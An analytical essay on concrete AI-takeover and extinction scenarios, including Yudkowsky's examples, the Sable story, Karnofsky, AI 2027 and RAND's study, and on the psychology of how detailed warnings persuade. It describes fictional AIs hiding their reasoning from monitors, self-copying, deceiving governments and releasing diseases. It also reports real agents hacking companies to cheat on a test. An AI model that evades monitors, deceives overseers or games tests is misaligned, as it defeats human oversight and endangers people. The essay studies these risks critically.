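The example has also drawn attention to Yudkowsky's forecasting record. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari 2025, the Guardian) reported this as a claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by then, but in the passage titotal quotes, 2010 is only the date by which Yudkowsky expected the technology to exist. The prediction was wrong on either reading, though, as Shariatmadari noted, a serial doom-monger can still be right.

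### AlphaFold 2

Later events have supported one part of Yudkowsky's example. In an early step, the AI works out a protein's folded shape from the order of its building blocks. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could do this without a computer the size of a planet. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that "one hears less of this" objection now.

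He deserves some credit for this. The critics had assumed that predicting a protein's final shape was as hard as calculating its every movement, but a system far short of superintelligence found a shortcut. The case is a reason to doubt claims that a task is beyond every possible AI.

However, AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the lab over roughly half a century, and nobody has a comparable collection of experiments on diamond machines. AlphaFold 2's success fits Eric Xing's view that discoveries depend on physical experiments about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's view that intelligence can do without them. In the 2008 version of Yudkowsky's example, the AI also had to design proteins that would do particular jobs together, which is harder than predicting a shape. Researchers have since made fast progress on design as well, but AlphaFold 2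 doesn't help with the steps from there to diamond machines, which are the ones titotal examined.

### "Burn all GPUs"

In the same 2022 list, Yudkowsky used another example, this time to show how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out what he calls a "pivotal act". He thinks that whoever builds the first aligned AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a misaligned one, and a pivotal act is a step that does this. Every such act he knew of that would work was too extreme for politicians to discuss, so he used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that companies use to train AI) as a placeholder. If anyone was outraged, he could truthfully say that he didn't advocate it and that it was a "mild overestimate" of the power required.

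The GPU example describes what a friendly AI would need to be able to do, and it is useful for testing safety proposals even if nobody expects it to happen. Yudkowsky can ask whether a plan for making AI safe would still work on a system able to destroy all the GPUs in the world. If the plan works only on weaker systems, he thinks a less careful company would build a dangerous system soon afterwards.

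Calling the example a placeholder didn't entirely spare Yudkowsky from criticism of the kind of plan it represented, which he did mean seriously. Christiano objected that an AI company with enough power to do something like this could also dictate terms to every government, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat. People can also easily leave out the disclaimer. After the TIME article, some people turned Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb a rogue data centre, as a last resort under a treaty, into a call to start a nuclear war, and someone who talks about burning all the GPUs in the world can expect similar treatment.

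### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a much longer example. Its second part is titled "One Extinction Scenario", according to SuperSummary's study guide, and Yudkowsky and Soares say there that nobody can know how events would really go. In the scenario, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and gives it hard math problems. Sable learns to think in a way that its monitors can't follow, and plants its intentions in a weaker version that the company releases publicly. Copies of that version steal money and computing power and recruit people to help them.

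Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so instead of killing everyone straight away, it spreads a disease that later gives them cancer. This delay deals with the objection from AI Impacts. Desperate for treatments, people give Sable more computers and let AI run more of the economy. Once it has enough robots or nanotechnology to manage without them, Sable kills people directly, or they die as a side effect of its industry. Unlike the nanotechnology example, the story covers means, access, motive and survivors.

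Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called it impressive, but he disliked its story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes human control. He thought it read like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", and that each new twist gave readers another chance to decide the whole thing sounded a bit crazy. He also objected that the plot depends on "parallel scaling", a technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. As far as he knew, nothing like it existed. The technique lets a single AI become dangerous very suddenly, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, while people with more moderate worries, like Alexander, expect many competing systems to improve over several years. He wrote that if they consider the technique likely, they should have argued for it, and if they don't, he couldn't see why they included it.

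Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, a rival story offered as a real forecast, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He was also writing in 2025, before a swarm of AI agents hacked companies to cheat on a test. The hacking in the Sable story sounds less strange now, but his complaint about parallel scaling still applies.

Clara Collier made a similar objection more forcefully in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk. She also worries about superintelligence and found parts of the story plausible, although she noticed that the tiny machines with "the strength of diamond" were back. She argued that "details matter" because slightly different stories support quite different policies. If one AI can suddenly outgrow everyone else, strict international limits on chips make sense. If several AIs improve gradually, people may catch them misbehaving and correct them. She complained that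 the book barely introduces the sudden jump, let alone defends it. Yudkowsky responded that his case doesn't depend on a sudden jump. If so, he and Soares could have left it out of the story and given Alexander and Collier less to object to.

Hostile reviewers were less interested in the details. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described the Sable chapters as near-future science fiction and found the book's argument "not well developed". In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf discussed with Adam Becker what had annoyed him about the book. Becker's "scathing" review in The Atlantic was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A more realistic Sable would probably not have won over any of them. Becker, for example, rejects the idea that a superintelligence is on its way.

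Most of the praise was for the book as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called it the best long explanation of why everyone would die in *Book Review*, though he would add "probably" to the title. Transformer's *Book Review* was sympathetic to the warning but said the book was not the masterpiece that would alert everyone to the danger. A reviewer in the Las Vegas Review-Journal found the projected results terrifying but some less convincing than others.

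Perhaps the best compliment to the story is that other people retold it. AI in Context, a video channel run by 80,000 Hours, adapted it into a 40-minute video and published a document explaining the changes. Most were made to simplify the plot or to make Sable more like current AI systems. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in raw numbers, while today's models reason in ordinary language. AI in Context thought capabilities like this could plausibly appear within a few years, but still brought Sable closer to existing systems, much as Alexander might have advised.

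### Safe, credible and vivid

A good stand-in example should be safe to publish, credible to specialists and vivid to people who know nothing about the subject, but it is hard to be all three.

| Example | Safe to publish? | Credible to specialists? | Vivid to lay readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondoid bacteria | Yes, since nobody can build them | Poor for the diamond version; opinion divides on other materials | Yes, but it strikes some people as ridiculous |
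| The dust mite | Yes | They have nothing to check | Yes, and very short |
| Burning all GPUs | Technically yes, though it can sound like a threat | Useful as a measure of power; Christiano objected to the plan behind it | Only if they know what a GPU is |
| Sable | Yes, since the story gives the effects of the disease and not how to make it | Partly; the sudden jump in ability is the main problem | Yes, though several reviewers found it too much like science fiction |

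Nielsen's paradox applies here too, because the steps that specialists find most believable are also the ones an attacker could copy. The usual way to make an example safe is to include a step that nobody can perform, such as the diamond machines, but that is the step titotal examined and found least believable. A speaker can avoid this by leaving the step out, as Yudkowsky did with the dust mite, but then a specialist has no reason to believe the example.

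Vivid details can make an example less credible. People remember a mosquito that kills you or an AI that gives the world cancer, but those details also remind sceptical readers of films. Alexander wants such stories to sound "eerily normal" and praises *AI 2027* for being boring. That is good advice for persuading people who already read about AI, but a boring story may lose readers who have never thought about the subject.

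It is easier to give an example that is both safe to publish and credible when the AI's advantage is its position rather than a secret technique. In Alexander's preferred story, people gradually give AI control of the economy because it makes business sense. No attacker could copy this, since it takes the cooperation of whole industries, and specialists can check each step against what companies already do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something faster, but they could use this story too, since a stand-in example doesn't have to match its author's forecast. However, a gradual handover isn't very exciting, and the story still needs a further step to explain how people would die once AI has control.

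## What happens when someone does spell out a route?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a version of the gradual handover in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he promised to be "much more specific" than in his earlier writing. He had found that many people think the idea of AI going to war with humans is "comical and wild", and he wanted it to feel serious. He also expected to talk past anyone who doubted that AI could win such a war, so he addressed that question first and set aside why AI systems would start one.

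Earlier accounts, such as Bostrom's, usually gave the AI abilities far beyond any person's. Karnofsky assumed only that it could do what a human can do when working remotely from a computer, and argued that it could win through numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that training would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run a single copy for:

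10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The company could instead run about 300 million copies for one year. That is equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky expects companies to use these systems everywhere because it is profitable. The AIs would mostly behave until they had a chance to win together, as a population often does before a revolution. They would need a base where people couldn't switch them off, so they might recruit humans to rent property for them, or hide their activity on a company's servers. He called this part "necessarily speculative" and offered it as a set of examples.

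His essay explains access well, but not how people would die. He used "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He also assumed that the copies would cooperate against people, which Barak and Edelman would dispute, since they expect most AI systems to remain tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did cooperate, but they were all trying to cheat on the same test, not to overthrow humanity.

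### Two stories from 2025

Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. He is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust. He called the story his "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction, and said he hoped a bit of foresight would keep it fictional. He compared himself to a mechanic checking Apollo 13 before launch, whose job is to say what could go wrong. In the story, a company's new model hides its goals, spreads copies of itself, helps to start a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases. Humanity does not go extinct, but only a small remnant survives, under the model's control.

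*AI 2027* came out two months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two others. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company they invented to avoid targeting a real one, according to The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). OpenBrain builds AI agents to write code and uses each generation to speed up work on the next. By late 2027 the agents do most of the research and no longer share their makers' goals. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and people survive. In the other, it races against a Chinese rival, and both countries let AI run factories and build robots for fear of falling behind. In mid-2030, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), the AI uses biological weapons to kill humanity, and "most are dead within hours". Machines then hunt down the survivors.

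Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that writing a complete story made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They also wanted to make concrete predictions, and to get critics to do the same, so that people could later see who had been right. Kokotajlo had already tried this in 2021, when he correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and models that reason step by step, but also predicted many things that didn't happen.

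*AI 2027* covers access in much more detail than the cause of death, with dozens of pages on the economics and politics of the race and a few sentences on the killing. That makes it safer to publish, but Eric Xing, who wants a chain of physical evidence, would find almost nothing to examine on the killing, the part he has most to say about. Larsen also worked on *AI 2040*, which considers other ways of developing and regulating AI. According to the CNN article in Scripps News, even its most optimistic scenario, with a global agreement on AI and humans settling in space, ends with machines taking over "at some vague juncture".

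### RAND's search for a route

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, came to the question as a sceptic. He explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he doubted that forecasts of a 0 to 10% chance of extinction were much use to policymakers. So he and two co-authors, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. They published the result in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

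RAND's researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation didn't count unless everyone died. They examined three cases, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their verdict on each.

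| Case | What an AI would need to do | Could this kill everyone? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Get weapons fired, through a role in the decision, by deceiving leaders or by taking control without permission | Probably not | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Obtain and spread it with the help of people or capable robots, then reach the survivors | Possibly | Unable to say how likely, but unable to rule it out |
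| Deliberate global heating | Organise chemical production on a huge scale and keep it secret | Yes | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what part AI would play |

The nuclear route failed because people are too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, it couldn't target everyone, ruin all the farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. CNN's article, by contrast, said that nuclear weapons are "generally understood" to be capable of killing all human life. RAND's finding is the better guide because the team calculated the effects.

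Disease would have trouble killing the last few people. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 out of eight billion, the death rate would have to be above 99.99995%. The team thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find them.

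People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer calculated that releasing an amount weighing less than the plastic people make each year would leave nowhere habitable. Andrew Ng had guessed that killing everyone would probably mean making the Earth uninhabitable, and RAND found this case the most convincing. It is an odd result for a study of AI, because most of the danger comes from the chemicals, and a government could threaten the same thing.

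In all three cases, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people.

The team concluded that extinction was not plausible unless someone or something was trying to cause it, and would be very hard even then. It also noted that an attacker could combine methods, so no single one had to kill everyone. Vermeer's summary was that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of humanity, but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because his team had expected to find no extinction scenario at all and described the heating case as a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis.

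Vermeer's advice shows how spelling out a route can help. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three each block a particular route and would be worth doing even if AI were harmless. His argument against shutting down AI development is weaker. He says a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, but someone can care a great deal about them and still think the risk outweighs them. Vermeer himself says it is plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally".

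### Does an AI have to kill everyone at once?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It first objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. The objection is logically sound, because one workable route would refute the hypothesis that there are none, but three failed routes couldn't prove it.

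The group's main objection was that RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of its population. If an AI gained control in a similar way, it could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. This removes RAND's hardest problem, reaching the last isolated survivors, because the AI wouldn't need to find them while they were hiding from it.

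The example shows that a stronger side can force a surrender with little effort, but not that an AI could get into that position or stay there. The German army was already inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. One commenter told the group that it "could have done with a concrete example" of its own. The group answered that anyone who controls a population can have people killed by very simple means, as past genocides show. That is true, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain control. The group suggested that an AI could do so by manipulating the media, or by hacking banks and hiring people to do what it needed.

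Others think that whether anyone survives makes no difference to policy. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, wrote in September 2026 that people would want the same policies if AI might kill 99% of humanity as if it might kill everyone. He is right about policies that aim to prevent the attack. But a government would have much more reason to build refuges and store food if it expected some people to survive than if it expected a hostile AI to hunt down the survivors.

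### Specialists on germs, warheads and robots

The September 2026 articles presented specific routes to experts in the relevant fields. Xing argued that most attempts to make a lethal virus would fail because every step has to go right. If biology were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

Larsen replied that an AI could get a human to do the work. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and he found it "very easy" to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Soares thought the AI might not need a person, because it could use an automated laboratory. Larsen's reply addresses access, and partly Xing's point about supply chains, since a working scientist can buy materials that a stranger can't, but it doesn't address Xing's other point, that most attempts would fail. An unwitting scientist would have to get every step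 right, perhaps after many failures, without anyone asking what the experiments were for.

Some evidence suggests that people try to use AI this way. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Anthropic said in September that it had blocked a request for help with research to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. The company acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines. The case is mainly relevant to misuse, because a filter on a chatbot's answers protects people from a malicious user but would do much less against an AI that was planning the attack itself.

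On nuclear weapons, Khlaaf said that engineers build nuclear systems to a much stricter standard than ordinary software, often with physical protection. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in only because someone carried it there on a USB drive, she said. Her example shows that an attacker couldn't get in over the internet, but also that one person's help could be enough to get around that barrier, and Larsen thinks an AI could obtain that kind of help. Still, damaging equipment in a nuclear plant is far easier than launching a missile, and according to RAND's analysis, even launching every missile wouldn't kill everyone.

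Lin thought that AI makes nuclear war somewhat more likely but that the danger still lies mainly in the weapons. He also thought AI researchers were prone to exaggerate because making a computer "spring to life" is so seductive. That may explain why some of them believe the warnings, but it isn't evidence about whether they are right. In November 2025 RAND looked at six ways AI could start a major war and judged that none was likely to do so directly, because leaders usually manage crises and nuclear deterrence still works. Soares doesn't rely on this route, since he expects an AI to come up with weapons of its own.

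The doubts about robots probably matter most, because they affect nearly every other route. RAND's researchers concluded, much as AI Impacts did, that an AI that killed off today's society would also kill itself. *AI 2027* avoids this by having the AI wait until it has a robot workforce. This makes the story more consistent, but its ending depends on robots that can build more robots. Musk's delays with Optimus suggest that such robots are not close, though the Existential Risk Observatory thinks that generally capable robots may not be far off.

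Security researchers have also criticised the idea that AI could take over every computer. Amodei warned in September that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, potentially causing billions of dollars in damage. Gulf News reported that some experts find this far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. He may be right about their motives, but in his reported remarks he doesn't identify which step would fail.

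Two journalists who cover AI, Grace Huckins and her editor, Will Douglas Heaven, disagreed over whether there is any realistic route when they answered readers' questions in MIT Technology Review's *Could AI really kill us all?* (2026). Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone. But in her view, the doomers' predictions about what AI would be able to do, and how hard it would be to control, had been unsettlingly accurate. She wrote that this didn't mean their worst predictions would come true, though it was reason enough to take them seriously.

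Heaven accepted that AI might kill a reader, perhaps through a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, but said it could not kill everyone. According to Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, a Turkish translation of the exchange, he added that people can invent any frightening story they like, but that such stories have no connection to what the technology can do or where it is heading. Business Today summarised his position more cautiously, as a claim that present-day AI offers no realistic pathway. Most people giving the warning would agree with that. They disagree with him about where the technology is heading, and Huckins has some evidence on that question, since the forecasts she mentions were about it.

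Her evidence supports some parts of the warning better than others. People who correctly predicted that AI would become capable and hard to control deserve more trust on those subjects, but they have no comparable record on disease, missiles or robots, the subjects on which the specialists disagree with them.

### Checking the story against events

*AI 2027* put dates on its early steps, so its forecasts could be checked. According to a self-assessment published in February 2026, the quantities predicted for 2025 had advanced at very roughly 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. One miss was a forecast that coding agents would score 85% on a standard software engineering test by mid-2025, when the best systems scored about 75%.

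If the whole story ran at 65% of its predicted speed, the first AI that can outperform the best human programmers would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028 rather than March 2027. The killing would move from mid-2030 to about 2033. This calculation is crude, because in the story AI speeds up its own development, so a small early delay could grow. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also graded their own predictions. But outsiders can check those grades, which nobody can do for a prediction that ruin will arrive in "a couple of years" or "a dozen".

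The incidents of 2026 also make part of the story look less strange. In the chapter for January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its latest agent might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Real agents had broken into other companies' systems by the summer of 2026, but they weren't trying to escape for good, so the match is only partial. Nothing so far tests the later chapters, in which the AI deceives two governments and then kills everyone. Even if the story's first two years proved entirely accurate, we would learn a lot about how fast AI improves but little about whether people would survive it.

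The same openness let critics find mistakes. In June 2025 titotal, who had examined Yudkowsky's nanobots, examined the model behind the dates. It tracked the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and one version assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then the total for infinitely many doublings is:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

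If the first doubling took four and a half months, the AI would be able to do tasks of unlimited length within 45 months, whatever length it could handle at the start. So, as titotal showed, changing the starting point made surprisingly little difference to the forecast. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model, but they defended the general shape of the curve, arguing that people can already work on projects of almost any length. The objection was about when powerful AI would arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares have never had to answer a similar objection because they don't publish an equation.

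The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble. Kokotajlo said that his best guess had been later than 2027 even when the scenario came out, but a year in a title is easy to remember. When his team moved its forecasts further back, the Guardian ran a headline in January 2026 saying that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably have been reminded of doomsday preachers who postpone the date.

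Sceptics who give details run the same risk. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued that large language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and cited OpenAI's trouble with GPT-5. About a year later, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The Brookings argument turned out wrong, but it was specific enough to check, unlike a general assurance that everything will be fine.

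A written scenario also gives other people something to cite. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an expert responding to a 2026 survey referred readers to *AI 2027* and to Yudkowsky and Soares's book for a description of a rapid takeover instead of supplying one. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist who had no such scenario to hand and described himself as sceptical asked an AI how it could plausibly cause human extinction. He found a few of its ideas "scarily plausible", including a superintelligence that seizes laboratories or doomsday weapons because someone has told it to end war, even though the word "seizes" leaves out everything that Xing and Khlaaf were asking about.

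In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to slow AI down, Vance worried that China would carry on if the United States paused, and that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI. In *AI 2027*, everyone dies after much the same fear leads OpenBrain and the American government to keep racing.

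## Do details make a warning more convincing?

A story such as *AI 2027* is less likely to come true than the bare claim that AI will kill everyone, because the claim would also be true if AI killed everyone some other way. Many people still find a story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found professional forecasters making the same kind of mistake.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some of the 115 participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The others estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. Yet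 the forecasters who judged both events gave them more than three times the probability. Another 245 students made the same mistake about a flood. The table gives the geometric means of the estimates, which keep a few high guesses from dominating.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Judged by | Event alone | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete suspension of US–Soviet relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
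| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They suspected people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland would have made a break in relations quite likely, and that raises people's estimate even though the invasion itself was improbable.

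Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did, although he could have had other reasons to kill him. In similar problems, a motive had this effect when it was plausible but people hadn't already thought of it. Someone who warns that an AI might kill people for the resources they use is giving a motive of this kind.

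The fallacy matters most for long stories. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

A listener who finds each step of a story likely may conclude that the whole story is likely, even though at least one step will probably fail. For the whole story to have an 80% chance of happening, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

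Tversky and Kahneman also described the opposite error, in which people tend to underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Few people would guess from looking at any one of the ten 5% routes that together they give about 40%. So someone who warns by telling a single detailed story may lead listeners to overrate that route and underrate the total.

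### Which group of forecasters was wrong?

The Istanbul experiment doesn't show that the detail misled anyone. Different people judged the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, which had been under martial law since December 1981. If so, their 0.14% was too low, and mentioning an invasion led the other group to consider a possibility they had missed. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong.

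The same ambiguity applies to AI. When Andrew Ng told senators that he saw no plausible path to extinction, he may have been right, or he may have overlooked one, like a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland. A story that raised his estimate of the risk could make it more or less accurate.

Tversky and Kahneman found a way to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second a higher figure than the first. Among students asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

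The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many supposed biases disappear when people work with frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's general programme but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings. That seems fair, since 25% of students still made the mistake with frequencies. Frequencies are also harder to use for extinction, because a survey can count 100 real men but there is only one Earth. A speaker could still ask in how many of 100 imaginary futures a scenario comes true, which might help people notice that one route is only part of the total risk.

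### Longer lists and smaller numbers

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their model, a person weighs the support that comes to mind for a hypothesis, s(H), against the support for the alternative, s(A):

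judged probability = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Listing details can change a listener's estimate of a risk even if the details tell them nothing new about the world. Suppose a listener gives 2 units of support to the description "AI kills everyone" and 8 to "humanity survives", and so estimates the chance of extinction at 20%. If a speaker then lists an engineered disease, a poisoned atmosphere and other causes, the support for extinction might rise to 4 and the estimate to 33%. If a sceptic instead lists ways people could survive, the support for survival might rise to 14, and the estimate would fall to 12.5%.

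People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. To test whether people were treating the list as a hint, the researchers asked each participant what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the participant's own phone number. The digit couldn't be a hint from the researchers, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

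So people's estimates of the risk from AI may depend partly on which side lists its scenarios. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories could lower those estimates simply by describing several ways humanity could survive, just as a list of weapons could raise them.

The effect isn't universal. Support theory says that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases where they didn't. Examples can also make an event seem less likely. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", presumably because the examples drew attention away from more common causes of death. Using diamond bacteria as the first example of an AI catastrophe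 may have the same effect.

Numbers can also weaken a list. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group read only about a single kind of flea. Another read a list of seven kinds that could carry it. The last group read the same list with each flea's own chance, such as 8%, and these chances added up to 58%. On an unmarked scale from 0 to 100, the 376 people whose answers counted rated the infection's likelihood as follows:

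| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea, with a 58% chance | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea, without separate chances | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea, with a small chance for each | 48 |

In another of their experiments, people judged a medicine that caused headaches in 70% of people more likely to cause one than a medicine that did so in 70.001%, because the second description listed the extra 0.001% as a separate cause. People seem to blend small numbers into their impression instead of adding them up.

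This is awkward for people who warn about AI and take sceptics' requests for detail seriously. Someone who lists ten routes to extinction will probably sound more alarming than someone who lists the same ten and writes 5% next to each, though the second person gives listeners much more to check. The experiments were about alternative causes, so they don't show how people react to a chain of steps like Carlsmith's or Ng's.

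### Dangers that are hard to picture

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning became more likely to expect that he would. In a later study, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company offered it.

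In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of imagining an illness affects how likely people think they are to catch it. They told students about an invented illness, describing either familiar symptoms, such as low energy and aching muscles, or symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. According to Big Think, imagining the symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch the disease only when the symptoms were easy to imagine. Students who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than those who had only read about them.

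If this applies to AI, the argument that a superintelligence would win by methods no human has thought of will be less convincing, because people can't picture such a defeat and some will take that as a sign that it won't happen. Jacob Coxon may have had the same effect when he said that it was very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, and Sherman's students were judging their own risk of an illness, a more familiar kind of question.

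A more detailed warning isn't necessarily more convincing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives being "disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines" as an example of a danger that feels abstract because nobody has experienced anything like it. The description is quite specific, but people have no memories to help them picture it. Films such as *The Terminator* supply a picture, but they also make the subject look like fiction.

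### Stories and statistics

A scenario like the one about Sable is also a story, and many experiments have tested how well stories persuade. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results in 2016 and found that hearing a story moved people's beliefs towards its message, with a correlation of about 0.17 across 37 studies. The effect is real but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation between people. A 2015 analysis by Fuyuan Shen and colleagues, which covered only health messages, found a much weaker correlation of about 0.06. Stories in audio or video were persuasive, but the effect of printed ones was too small to distinguish from zero.

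In 2020, Traci Freling and colleagues found that statistics were more persuasive than stories overall, but that stories did better when people were emotionally involved, for example because they faced a severe threat to their own health. Human extinction is a severe threat, but people may not feel that it threatens them personally.

These studies mostly concern subjects such as smoking and cancer screening, where people already accept that the danger exists. A story about a smoker only has to make that danger vivid, but a story about an AI that kills everyone also has to persuade readers that the risk is real. A reader who stops to object to parallel scaling, as Scott Alexander did, is probably no longer absorbed in the plot.

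### Tornadoes, duct tape and the colour orange

The best evidence for being specific comes from research on emergencies. In 1990 Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed several decades of work on emergency warnings for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They found that people were more likely to protect themselves when a warning came from a source they trusted and told them what the hazard was, where and when it would strike, and what to do. Most people who hear a first warning look out of the window, turn on the television or call a relative before acting, and a vague message leaves them more to find out. In later experiments with phone alerts, fuller messages also worked better, and in 2016 American regulators raised the limit on their length from 90 characters to 360.

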